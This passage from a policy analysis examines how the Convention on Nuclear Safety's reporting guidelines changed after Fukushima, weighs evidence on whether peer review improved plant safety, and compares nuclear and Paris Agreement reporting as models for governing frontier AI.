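They also set up a working group on effectiveness and transparency, open to every party, to list actions for strengthening the Convention and consider whether the treaty needed amending. The group reported to the Review Meeting in 2014, and its proposals led to the fifth revision of the reporting guidelines. Effectiveness and transparency could conflict, given the worry that publicity makes governments less frank, and the parties kept publication voluntary in the guidelines.

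### What entered the guidelines, and when

Comparing the revisions shows that nearly all the lessons of Fukushima entered in two steps, in April 2013 and January 2015.

| New item | First revision to include it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of several reactors at one site | Revision 4, April 2013 | Site evaluation (Article 17) |
| One natural event causing another | Revision 4 | Siting and design (Articles 17 and 18) |
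| Loss of infrastructure and of access to the site | Revision 4 | Site evaluation (Article 17) |
| Additional staff for a severe accident | Revision 4 | Human resources (Article 11) |
| Results of peer review missions, as a standard part of the summary | Revision 4 | Summary |
| Emergency plans and procedures for sites with several reactors | Revision 5, January 2015 | Articles 16 and 19 |
| Spent fuel pools in preventing and limiting severe accidents | Revision 5 | Design (Article 18) |
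| Natural hazards worse than the plant was designed for | Revision 5 | Design (Article 18) |
| Re-evaluation of assumptions about hazards | Revision 5 | Safety assessment (Article 14) |
| Plans for peer review missions, and steps to publish their reports | Revision 5 | Summary |

The item on chains of natural events shows that a list can include each hazard separately and still omit a dangerous combination. The third revision of the IAEA text gave external flooding and earthquakes as separate examples, so a drafter could describe a plant's defences against each without considering an earthquake that cut off the grid an hour before a wave disabled the generators. The fourth revision added "tsunami caused by an earthquake" as an example.

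Spent fuel pools had a similar history. Earlier guidelines treated on-site storage of spent fuel as a matter of waste management under Article 19. During the accident, officials feared that the pool at Unit 4 had lost its water and that the fuel would overheat. In the fifth revision, the IAEA text made clear that measures against severe accidents should cover the entire installation, including the pools.

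The parties also strengthened some existing wording. Before the accident, the guidelines suggested describing how the regulator was separated from agencies that promoted nuclear energy. The IAEA text of 2013 added that parties should describe how the regulator's independence was assured, and the 2015 text specified independence "in making its safety-related decisions". To answer fully under that wording, Japan would have had to explain what happened when NISA and the minister disagreed, not just provide an organisation chart and describe who delegated what to whom.

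Another change in 2013 addressed the use of national averages by asking parties to summarise significant safety assessment results for individual plants, "and not only according to their type and generation". In the introduction and summary of Japan's 2010 report, Fukushima Daiichi appears only on a map and in a table of plants licensed to burn fuel containing plutonium. The revised guidelines also "strongly encouraged" parties to report the results of peer review missions, where the earlier version had only "encouraged" them to do so.

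These changes were sensible but slow. The fourth revision appeared 25 months after the accident and the fifth almost four years after it. The reports for the 2017 meeting were the first ordinary ones that could follow the fifth revision. Parties could cover the new subjects earlier, and the special reports of 2012 gave them a reason to.

The lists for individual articles have hardly changed since 2015. The sixth revision, which the IAEA published in January 2018, added a paragraph recording that the parties had adopted the Vienna Declaration, but did not suggest reporting on it. The main visible change in the IAEA text of November 2023 was to drop the printed copy and raise the file size limit from 5 to 30 megabytes. The eighth revision, of March 2025, followed the reform of the Country Groups and left the lists unchanged.

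As a result, the current lists do not include armed conflict or artificial intelligence, although both were among the shared issues that the parties named in April 2026. Russian forces had occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant for well over a year before the seventh revision appeared. The parties have dealt with these subjects through recommendations for the next reports, which they can agree on more quickly than changes to the guidelines. Each recommendation applies to only one round of reports, whereas an item in the guidelines stays until it is removed.

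### How the parties change the guidelines

Any change needs consensus under Article 22, and most of the work happens before the parties meet to adopt it. The chair's report of the IAEA's *Fifth Organizational Meeting of Contracting Parties* (2009) shows the usual route:

1. A party writes a proposal, using a template from the secretariat.
2. The secretariat posts it on the Convention's secure website, where other parties can comment on it and develop it.
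3. An open-ended working group, which any party may join, discusses the proposal and tries to agree on a text.
4. The parties adopt the text by consensus at a Review Meeting or an extraordinary meeting.
5. The IAEA publishes it as a new revision.

At that 2009 meeting, the parties sent the working group five ideas, including guidance on how to review another country's report, longer presentations for countries starting a nuclear programme, and more variation in the membership of Country Groups. Some were slow to take effect. For example, the parties kept ranking countries by the size of their nuclear programmes until 2024.

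Publication can also lag behind adoption. The parties adopted the third revision at their first extraordinary meeting, which the IAEA dates to 28 September 2009, but the agency did not issue it as a circular until 18 months later, after Japan had already used it. Anyone judging an old National Report therefore needs to know which text the parties had adopted when the country wrote it, and the dates on the IAEA's list of revisions can be misleading.

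The parties adopt the guidelines by consensus, so one government can block an item that would embarrass it. The need for consensus probably also explains why so much of the text uses phrases such as "where appropriate". But it also means that no party can dismiss the guidelines as imposed by others. After Fukushima, when nobody could deny the problem, the parties reached consensus on the guidelines twice in under four years, while the attempt to amend the treaty failed.

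### The 2026 decisions

The editorial review that the parties agreed on in April 2026 covers both sets of guidelines and the rules of procedure. Approving its terms of reference by a one-month silence procedure avoids the need for a meeting but still lets any party veto them.

The documents would benefit from the attention. The first paragraph of the reporting guidelines used to refer to the reports "required under Article 5". The seventh revision changed this to "required and Article 5", which makes no sense, and the IAEA text of 2025 repeats the mistake. Coordinating the three documents should also help, because a change in one can leave cross-references in another out of date.

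It may be hard to keep the review purely editorial. The guidelines use "should", "could", "is encouraged" and "might" for different degrees of expectation, and an editor who made them uniform would change what parties expect of one another. Replacing "could" with "should" in the sentence on IAEA safety standards, for example, would reopen an argument that dates from the drafting of the treaty. A strictly editorial review would also not add items on new subjects such as armed conflict, so a party would have to propose those separately.

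When the parties hold their planned discussion of reactor types, they will have to deal with the words "land-based" and "power plant" in the Convention's definition, which best suit large, fixed power stations. A reactor on a barge moored in a harbour is not obviously land-based, although an accident there could harm the nearby town just as badly. A small reactor that supplies only heat to a factory may not count as a power plant.

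New guidelines cannot settle this, because the text of the treaty prevails over them. The parties could agree on how to read the definition, or they could try to amend it, though they would face the same difficulties as Switzerland did. Until then, a country can report on such a reactor voluntarily, as the guidelines have invited parties to do since 2015. If it does not, its neighbours have no right under the Convention to a report on a reactor outside the definition.

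## Whether reporting has improved nuclear safety

It is easier to show that governments value the Convention on Nuclear Safety than that it has made any plant safer. Its supporters make three separate claims: that writing a National Report makes a government examine its own arrangements, that other parties' questions and findings change what the government does, and that plants become safer as a result. A government could learn a lot from writing its report and change nothing, or hire more inspectors without making any reactor less likely to fail.

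The effect of reporting on plant safety is especially hard to test. Severe accidents are too rare for their number to show much, and almost every country with reactors has joined the Convention, so there is no comparison group of non-members.

### What the parties told the GAO

The GAO's April 2010 study is the fullest account of what the parties think. The GAO surveyed 64 parties between October and December 2009, and 32 replied, including 19 with nuclear plants. It also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, eight of which had not completed the survey, so it heard from 40 parties in all.

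| Answer | Share of the 32 respondents |
|---|---|
| The Convention has been very or somewhat useful in strengthening safety, at home and worldwide | Nearly all |
| National Reports have improved in quality over the past ten years | Three-quarters |
| The Convention has "greatly" improved communication about safety | More than half |
| The lack of performance metrics limits the Convention's usefulness | Half |
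| A lack of resources has limited work on the National Report | Almost half |
| A lack of resources has limited attendance at Review Meetings | Half |
| A lack of resources has made it harder to send someone to every Country Group | More than three-quarters |

The GAO's conclusions put the figure on metrics at "more than half", but its summary and main text both give it as half.

The survey is most convincing on self-assessment, because regulators can tell whether writing a report made them re-examine something, whereas they can't easily tell whether the Convention has made their reactors safer. Most respondents reported that preparing the report had improved their opportunities to examine their own nuclear programme. NRC officials told the GAO that regulators and plant operators have to think about even routine procedures when they know their peers will scrutinise them.

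Respondents also had reasons to rate the Convention favourably. Many were probably the same officials who write the reports and attend the meetings in Vienna, and governments that thought the Convention pointless had little reason to reply. The GAO compared the parties that replied with those that did not, and found a similar mix of regions, nuclear programmes and years of membership. This is reassuring about the sample, but it does not show that the half that did not reply held the same opinions.

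The GAO study's biggest limitation is that it predates Fukushima. The GAO promised not to identify respondents, but its totals show that Japan was one of them. The parties that responded ran 404 of the world's 437 reactors. Japan had 54, so all the other countries together had only 383. Japan was probably among the parties that found the Convention useful, and three of its reactors melted down about 15 months later.

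Parties continued to praise the process after the accident, though this is still the participants' own opinion. At the 2017 Review Meeting they credited it with encouraging "continuous self-assessment and improvement", according to an account on the website of BNARI, a Ghanaian research institute.

The process costs little. The IAEA estimated that it spent nearly $118,000 supporting the 2008 Review Meeting, and the US government spent about $725,000 preparing for it and taking part. Reporting does not have to achieve much to justify these costs, although small regulators may find it hard to spare the staff time.

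### The argument over metrics

The GAO recommended that the State Department and the NRC encourage parties to report performance metrics, which track results over time, such as the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor. The GAO argued that without these metrics there was no systematic way to measure where and how safety had improved. It suggested the indicators of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which covered 11 areas of plant performance, including automatic shutdowns and industrial accidents. A quarter of respondents were already using metrics to measure their own progress towards the Convention's goals.

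The State Department generally agreed with the GAO, but warned that it would be hard to find metrics that were meaningful across so many countries' programmes and to reach consensus on which to use. The NRC (2010) also agreed in a letter to Congress that July, but it planned to ask other parties only for "supplemental information" that could help measure progress, which might not include a common figure. The proposal was meant for the April 2011 Review Meeting, which took place weeks after the Fukushima accident.

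Fifteen years after the GAO's recommendation, the eighth revision of the reporting guidelines still contained no common metric. Even the incident statistics it suggests depend on each country's own reporting criteria.

The objection that plants differ too much is partly right. A reactor with very sensitive protection systems may shut down more often than one that tolerates larger faults, and be safer because of it. A country with one reactor might have no automatic shutdowns one year and three the next, while the average for a large fleet barely moves. These differences are a good reason not to rank countries, but a weaker reason to reject the GAO's proposal, which was mainly meant to help each country track its own progress. A country can do that as long as it counts the same thing in the same way each time.

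I would worry more about what the usual metrics leave out.

A plant could have an excellent record on shutdowns and industrial accidents while its sea wall was far too low, because neither figure measures flood protection. Reviewers might learn more from figures on whether known problems get fixed, such as how many recommendations from a peer review mission remain open after three years, or how old each site's latest flood study is. Both are easy to measure and depend little on reactor design.

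### Whether a Challenge changes anything

If review changes what governments do, there should be signs of it in how they respond to their Challenges. Canada entered the 2026 review with four, according to CNSC's *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a presentation by the Canadian regulator's staff. Reviewers closed two of them:

- approve and implement a revised nuclear emergency plan for Ontario;
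- improve the regulator's capacity to assess licence applications for other nuclear technologies.

The other two stayed open. Canada still had to update its national guidance on emergency planning, and federal departments had to give developers more certainty about environmental assessments.

The two closures show that work was finished, but not that the review caused it. The wording of the Ontario Challenge suggests that the province was already revising the plan when reviewers recorded the Challenge, so it might have finished just as quickly without the review.

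The CNSC's staff also observed that the peer review is "not always robust". For example, parties sometimes draft their own Challenges. A government that does this can choose work it has already planned and funded, then report success three years later. The criticism is more credible because Canada is a committed participant. It sent 254 questions to 22 parties in the latest cycle, and the same presentation calls the process valuable.

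Sweden's regulator grew by a quarter in two years while it had a Challenge on expertise, but it was also preparing for new reactors and responding to an IAEA mission. The cases in the GAO study leave similar doubts:

- Representatives of China and Pakistan said the Convention had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent and effective. This would be an important result in two growing nuclear programmes, but the GAO did not identify the laws or decisions involved.
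- After questions about its 2008 report, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation protection standards with state governments and licence holders. The link to the review is clear, but the commitment was only to hold a discussion.
- Russian regulators said that people who had met at Review Meetings went on to start a joint Russian and Finnish project to help the two countries' plant operators communicate better. This is a practical result, though its effect on safety is unknown.

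A budget request or ministerial paper that cited a Challenge as the reason for a decision would be much better evidence. Researchers could look for such documents in countries that publish both their Country Review Reports and their regulators' budgets.

The review may help in a more modest way, by making it harder for a regulator to let recommendations lapse. Canada's new Challenge, for example, is to finish acting on an independent assessment of its regulator's safety culture. The assessment had already found the problems, but Canada must now tell other governments in its next report what it has done about them.

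In April 2026 the parties also asked the presidency of the Review Meeting to survey how effective the Convention's processes are, with a focus on the latest changes, according to the IAEA's summary. The presidency does not appear to have published any results yet. The answers could help with problems the CNSC's staff reported, such as shortened sessions and inconsistent findings. But a survey about processes is unlikely to reveal much about the condition of plants.

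### Other reasons plants may have become safer

Several other programmes have tried to make nuclear plants safer over the same period, often with more money or better access to the plants.

The IAEA began sending teams to review the operation of individual plants in 1983, 13 years before the Convention entered into force. By the end of 2009, it had carried out 155 of these missions in 32 countries, and 44 missions to regulators in 26 countries. World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026) describes a 16-day visit to one South Korean reactor by an IAEA team that included experts from eight countries. Under the Convention, a Country Group spends a few hours reviewing each country and does not visit plants.

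A team on site can also watch how people work. The IAEA's 2025 safety report notes that missions continue to make recommendations on leadership and safety culture, which are hard to judge from a document. IAEA officials told the GAO that countries carry out a high proportion of the missions' recommendations, although the agency was assessing its own service. Coverage was also uneven. By the end of 2009, France had hosted 21 plant missions for its 58 reactors, and Japan five for its 54.

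Plant operators have their own system of peer review through WANO, which they founded in 1989. Every organisation that runs a nuclear power plant is a member. WANO assesses plants, compares their performance and helps members share good practice, so an operator may fix a problem because of WANO before its government writes a National Report.

Foreign aid paid for much of the work on Soviet-designed reactors. The United States and 20 other countries and international organisations contributed $1.9 billion to improve safety in the countries that operated them. The US Department of Energy concentrated on physical improvements to the reactors, while the NRC helped to strengthen the regulators. It is therefore hard to credit the Convention with stronger regulators in Eastern Europe. The GAO's tables do not include China or Pakistan among the named recipients of US aid, so the two countries' statements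 about the Convention are somewhat more persuasive, although both had hosted IAEA missions to their regulators.

The prospect of joining the European Union gave some governments a much stronger incentive than peer review did. Lithuania and Russia both operated RBMKs, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, and the Convention entered into force for both on the same day in October 1996. Lithuania shut its RBMKs permanently because the EU made closure a condition of membership. Russia was still running 11 of them in 2010. Russian regulators told the GAO that all 11 had received adequate safety upgrades, so the Convention may have contributed to improvements there, but it does not explain why only Lithuania closed its reactors.

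The State Department correctly objected that the Convention was never meant to give anyone authority to shut down a reactor, although Article 6 says that a country should plan to close a plant it cannot upgrade. The EU could offer membership in return for closure, while the other parties to the Convention could offer only advice and criticism.

These influences also overlap with the Convention. The EU's 2009 nuclear safety directive turned some of the Convention's obligations into European law. Experts from EU countries now examine selected safety subjects across the Union, according to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group's *Topical Peer Reviews*. A Swedish official who had helped draft the Convention told the GAO that IAEA missions were increasingly used to measure parties' safety standards, and that parties faced peer pressure to host them. Some of the Convention's effect may therefore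 come through inspections and laws that it does not require.

### Persuasion or enforcement

Legal scholars disagree about whether a treaty without penalties can do more than this. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states are generally inclined to keep their promises. In their view, states that fail usually do so because they lack resources or their obligations are unclear, so help and discussion work better than punishment. The IAEA takes a similar view in its brochure on the Convention, where it treats "non-coercive" peer review as central to the treaty's effectiveness. Günther Handl was also favourable, and in the title of an article listed on the NEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* web page, he describes the IAEA safety conventions as an example of successful "treaty management".

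Michel Montjoie, a French researcher in public law, was more critical. In the NEA's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 96* (2015), he described the procedures for ensuring that states carry out the nuclear safety conventions as "either weak or even non-existent". He considered the Chayes theory somewhat idealistic, noting evidence that the sanctions used by the EU and the World Trade Organization lead states to implement treaties better. He also cited Pierre Strohl's argument that a treaty with vague obligations needs stricter checks to compensate, whereas the Convention has both vague obligations and weak checks.

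Handl argued that the IAEA safety standards had become enforceable in practice because states generally applied them. Montjoie replied that this was inconsistent with the absence of sanctions. Montjoie's argument is stronger, because a rule can be widely followed without anyone being able to enforce it. But wide adoption of the standards would still make plants safer, even if they are not enforceable.

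Penalties do not guarantee success either. Montjoie himself observed that the non-binding compliance procedures of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had worked better than the potentially binding ones of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He attributed this mainly to states' willingness to carry out each treaty.

The Chayes theory fits some nuclear cases, such as countries without reactors that fail to report because they lack qualified staff. It fits Japan before Fukushima less well, because Japan had the money and expertise to act on its reviewers' Challenge about back-fitting.

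*The Convention on Nuclear Safety for Nuclear Power Plants* (Chirtes, 2025) examines how the Convention developed between 1996 and 2021. It finds that the treaty was not amended, even after Fukushima, and that changes were made through its review procedures, the Vienna Declaration and safety standards. This is good evidence that the system can adapt without an amendment, but it does not show that these changes made plants safer.

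Environmental treaties offer an option between peer review and sanctions. Under the Montreal Protocol, an Implementation Committee examines the facts and possible causes of individual cases of non-compliance and recommends to the parties how to respond. A similar committee for nuclear safety could follow up a worrying answer between Review Meetings instead of waiting three years for the next report. It would still depend on the government to act, but reviewers would have more than one short session to pursue their concerns.

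## Nuclear safety reports and climate pledges as models for frontier AI

Governments already report to one another on shared dangers under two different kinds of treaty. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, every party reports on the same general duties. The Paris Agreement on climate change lets each party set its own target and report its progress, an arrangement known as pledge and review. Frontier AI is more like nuclear safety than climate change on most points, but some of its features could make both models fail.

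### How the Paris Agreement works

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015 to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party must submit a national pledge every five years but decides for itself how much to promise. One country might pledge to halve its emissions and another only to slow their growth. Each pledge must come with enough information for outsiders to understand it, such as the base year, the gases and industries it covers, and the assumptions behind it. A party must pursue policies aimed at meeting its target, but missing the target does not in itself breach the treaty.

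Parties also report every two years on their emissions and progress, with more flexibility for the poorest countries and small islands. International experts review these reports, and other governments can then ask questions. Every five years the parties assess whether their combined efforts are enough. The latest pledges were due in February 2025, but the UN climate secretariat had received new ones from only 64 of the 195 parties by the end of September and 113 by mid-November. The United States left the agreement in January 2026. A larger share of parties to the nuclear Convention, 85 of 98, submitted reports that year, though describing existing arrangements is easier than promising new cuts.

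### Comparing the two models

| Feature | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Paris Agreement | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How states regulate plants and companies run them | Mainly greenhouse gas emissions | Mainly how companies build, test and release models |
| Main commitment | General duties, the same for all | A target that each party sets | No global binding duties specific to frontier safety |
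| Where harm falls | At home first, then on neighbours | Mostly on other countries | Potentially anywhere |
| Adding up national efforts | Makes little sense | Essential | Makes little sense |
| Responsible organisation | Licensed plant operator | Many, across the whole economy | A few large companies, mostly without licences |
| Technical basis | Detailed IAEA standards, which are optional | Common methods for counting emissions | Early standards and immature tests |
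| States that matter most | 37 with plants, and their neighbours | Nearly all, though a few emit most | Very few |
| Regular cycle | Three years | Two years for reports, five for pledges | None, while new models appear within months |

The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its target but requires all of them to count emissions by common methods. Countries in the Convention on Nuclear Safety accept common duties but can largely choose which figures to report. An AI agreement could combine the stricter part of each, with common duties and a few figures that every country counts in the same way.

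### Which side frontier AI falls on

Climate policy has a natural unit, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but there is no agreed threshold for danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025) found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms also let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, so two of the researchers they cite suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Kamel (*The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, 2024) makes a similar objection to treating some amount of compute as the equivalent of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material.

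A country could therefore cut its training compute by 20 per cent and still produce a more dangerous model the following year. Compute is more useful for deciding which companies should report. The European Union's AI Act uses it in roughly this way, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Those duties are mostly practices, such as assessing risks and protecting the model from theft, so in this respect AI is much closer to nuclear safety than to climate policy.

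Emission cuts add up across countries, so the world keeps most of the benefit even if one country in ten makes no cuts. National efforts on AI safety don't add up in the same way. If thieves copy a dangerous model from one company, good security at nine others does little to limit the damage. A global average of AI safety wouldn't show the weakest company's security, which matters most. Nuclear safety is similar, since a well-run plant in France does not make up for a badly run one elsewhere.

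The comparison with nuclear safety is weaker when it comes to who suffers the harm. A reactor accident usually first harms the country that allowed it, which gives that country's government a strong reason to listen to criticism. A criminal could use an AI model from one country to attack a hospital in another, and the company that made the model and that company's government might both still profit from it. In this respect AI looks more like climate change. But the countries with the leading AI companies have many computers that could be attacked and many people who use the models, so they have more reason to act than a country whose emissions mainly harm others. Countries without such companies need a way to question those that have them, like the one the nuclear Convention gives its 61 parties without nuclear plants.

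### Duties, regulators and standards

AI most clearly lacks an equivalent of the nuclear Convention's binding general duties. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies made voluntary safety commitments and governments issued a statement. That September, the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature. However, Villalobos and Maas point out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that the treaty focuses less on risks from advanced models and makes exceptions for private companies, national security, defence and work done before a model is deployed. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls within those exceptions.

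Copying the nuclear reporting guidelines without the duties behind them would create a system closer to the Paris Agreement. Each government would report on whatever it had decided to do, and reviewers could criticise a weak plan but could not point to a duty the government had failed to meet. States would first have to agree on a short list of common duties. The list could be as general as the nuclear one, for example requiring each state to have a competent authority and to make developers responsible for the safety of their models.

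Nuclear reviewers can also expect each country with plants to have a licensed company and a regulator. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, which Kamel describes, Senator Peter Welch argued that nobody builds a reactor without a licence and that AI should work the same way. The United States still has no such requirement for AI. President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and Congress has not replaced it. Britain and several other countries have institutes that test models, but these are not regulators and cannot stop a release.

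This gap does not rule out the nuclear model, because several countries lacked an independent regulator when governments negotiated the Convention. The lack of technical standards for AI is a more serious problem. By 1994 engineers had decades of experience with reactors, and the IAEA has kept adding to its standards since, with eight new specific safety guides in 2024. International bodies are writing AI standards too, but a new AI regulator would have far less settled knowledge to draw on than a new nuclear one.

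Very few states are at the frontier. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international governance can focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that this depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power. If better algorithms let smaller companies catch up, international governance would have to cover many more of them.

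Having so few states makes an agreement easier to negotiate but peer review harder. If the United States and China were the only reviewers, and each had to agree to the findings about itself, they would probably record very little. In the nuclear review, the two countries shared a Country Group with 12 others in April 2026. Countries without frontier companies could fill the role of those other members in an AI review. They would need expertise, but a country can sometimes ask a useful question without having run the technology. Singapore, which has no nuclear power plants, asked Canada how the Canadian regulator had reviewed its own rules.

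### What people have actually proposed

Much of the debate about an "IAEA for AI" concerns a different part of the IAEA's work, its safeguards system, under which inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and found that the IAEA, particularly its safeguards department, was the most prominent example for enforcing standards or restrictions. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* describes access to information about AI chips and the right to inspect large data centres as a key part of the idea.

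Critics have mostly attacked the same idea. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, took the safeguards system as the model and argued that it was a poor fit for AI. Critics often object that inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot easily find or count software. This is a serious problem for an inspection system, but it matters much less for the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which governments describe their laws, regulators and companies, and nobody counts uranium.

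The Convention itself has received very little attention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and its discussion never mentions the Convention. The closest of its four categories is domestic safety regulation, which includes work on the US nuclear regulator, liability law and incident reporting. Hatz also cites a 2024 article by Seokki Cha about lessons from the IAEA's nuclear safety rules, which is closer to the Convention than the works on weapons inspections are.

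The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites the Convention only in a footnote. The Beijing-based organisation presents nuclear safety as a model of inspection, technical assistance and cooperation that could help AI governance establish "credible compliance mechanisms". In the footnote, it credits the Convention with ensuring that plants operate safely and with improving safety through peer review. The Convention does work through peer review, but the evidence does not support the claim that it ensures safe operation. The inspections come from a different treaty, on nuclear weapons, so anyone who wanted credible compliance would have to decide which of the two treaties to copy.

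Some proposals resemble the Convention without being based on it. Maas and Villalobos describe one by Ho and others for an international body that would set AI standards and could monitor compliance partly through self-reporting. Under another, by Trager and others, each country would regulate AI itself, and an international organisation would certify whether its rules met a common standard. Countries could then restrict trade with uncertified countries, which makes this proposal much tougher than nuclear peer review.

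Climate comparisons have a similar gap, because they often refer to something other than the Paris pledges. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) recommended an agency inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. Such a panel could help governments agree on the risks of AI, but they would still have to decide what to promise one another.

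### The case for limited analogies

Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ greatly. A comparison can supply concepts, show which past mistakes to avoid and make ambitious ideas seem possible. In a 2023 article published by CIRSD, Backovsky and Bryson also answered critics of the nuclear comparison and asked where it no longer applies.

The warnings are probably the most useful part. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Belfield's plan may face this objection. It would allow countries to import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.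 That would give governments a strong reason to join, but a country that was behind could easily see the plan as a way to keep it behind.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety began with modest demands to attract members, and a later Swiss attempt to add a firmer rule failed. An AI agreement that began the same way might also stay weak.

### The framework convention alternative

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention to deal with this problem. Under such a convention, states first agree on goals, general duties and a permanent forum, and then add detailed agreements called protocols. The 1992 UN climate convention works this way. For AI, governments could start before they agree on everything, by agreeing now on the general aim of preventing dangerous misuse and negotiating rules for testing models later.

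The first stage would look a lot like the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Villalobos and Maas note that framework conventions often require states to take "measures" or "steps" towards a goal, as most articles of the nuclear convention do. But the nuclear convention has no second stage, since its parties have never added a binding technical protocol.

Villalobos and Maas accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a broad treaty that also includes specific obligations wherever states already agree. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas would also list the planned protocols at the start and set timetables for negotiating them. This is sensible, though a timetable cannot make a government agree. The proposal is compatible with nuclear-style reports, which could show which countries were ready for firmer rules.

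### Reports or verified limits

Some researchers think reports are not enough. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international arrangements and concluded that verification is essential. Their most worrying case is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection system and relies heavily on what states choose to disclose. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while the treaty was in force, and defectors revealed the programme.

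This is strong evidence against relying on reports to enforce a ban, but weaker evidence against reports about regulation, because the incentive to lie is different. A government that is secretly making a banned weapon will not put it in a report. Japan, by contrast, admitted before Fukushima that it had no back-fitting system, so even an incomplete report gave reviewers something to act on. For AI, a report could usefully cover how a country supervises its developers, but it would be almost useless for detecting whether the country was secretly training a model above an agreed limit.

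The IAEA's safeguards staff check states' reports against inspectors' findings and other information, such as news reports, satellite images and trade records (Krawec, 2026). Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* examines 24 of the agency's tools and assesses in detail how feasible three of them would be for AI. It rates a public database of open information as highly feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. It gives compulsory lists of data-centre hardware a low score because no international body has the power to demand them.

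Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that goes further. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a company's models, security and management, and a network of government AI institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from July 2026, also looks to treaties that limit what states may do, and cites several arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow alongside the Paris Agreement.

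Verification has its own limits, because powerful governments decide how to respond to what inspectors find. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) uses Iran as its main example. IAEA inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, and sanctions led to a deal in 2015, but the United States withdrew from it three years later. When Syria broke the ban on chemical weapons, Russia protected it from tougher action in the UN Security Council. Governments also have to agree that the danger is real. Wasil notes that the atomic bombings of 1945 made the risk of nuclear weapons obvious, whereas experts still disagree about how and when advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

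Reports are easier to start with than inspections because they require less access and less trust. If governments later agree on a limit to AI development, they will need inspections as well.

### Rivalry and secrecy

The Convention on Nuclear Safety avoids much military rivalry by covering only civil power plants. AI has no such clear boundary between civil and military use. A company may sell the same model to a bank and an army, and a model that finds flaws in software can help people fix those flaws or exploit them. An AI treaty that left out all military work might miss some of the most dangerous systems, but the leading governments might refuse to join one that included it.

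Commercial rivalry is also stronger in AI than in nuclear power. Operators of nuclear plants in different countries seldom compete for the same customers, and an accident at one damages the reputation of all, so they have good reasons to share lessons. AI companies compete directly, and each may fear that a safety delay will help its rivals. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and others in which investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. Although this result is theoretical, it is a reason not to judge a country's report only by how much its companies spend on safety.

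A useful AI report could also reveal too much. Details of how testers got round a model's safeguards would help criminals exploit the weakness as well as help reviewers understand it. Companies want to keep their training methods from competitors. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly because of concerns about proprietary information.

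One advantage of the nuclear approach is that national regulators see the confidential material and give foreign reviewers only an account of it. The Canadian regulator, for example, described two design problems to South Korea without naming the companies. An AI authority could do the same, but this would work only if it had seen the evidence itself and other governments trusted its account. Hatz cites research by Ding on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China over nuclear safety, which found that sharing more complex technology requires closer cooperation and a high degree of trust. Governments could share a general account of their laws fairly easily, but would find it harder to share detailed test methods.

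### Tests that cannot certify safety

Reviewers can do little with a report if nobody knows how to measure the risk. According to Scholefield and colleagues, researchers do not yet know how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive evaluations of AI models. Small changes to the wording of a test can significantly change the result. The UK's AI institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

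This would make countries hard to compare. Suppose one country's testers ask a model a fixed list of questions, while another's spend weeks trying to bring out its full abilities. The second team may report more dangerous abilities in the same model. The second country would then look worse because its team had tested more carefully, a problem that nuclear incident statistics share.

A high score on a test of dangerous abilities can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer difficult biology questions but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Others want developers to prove that their models are safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries, but concede that nobody can yet prove this completely.

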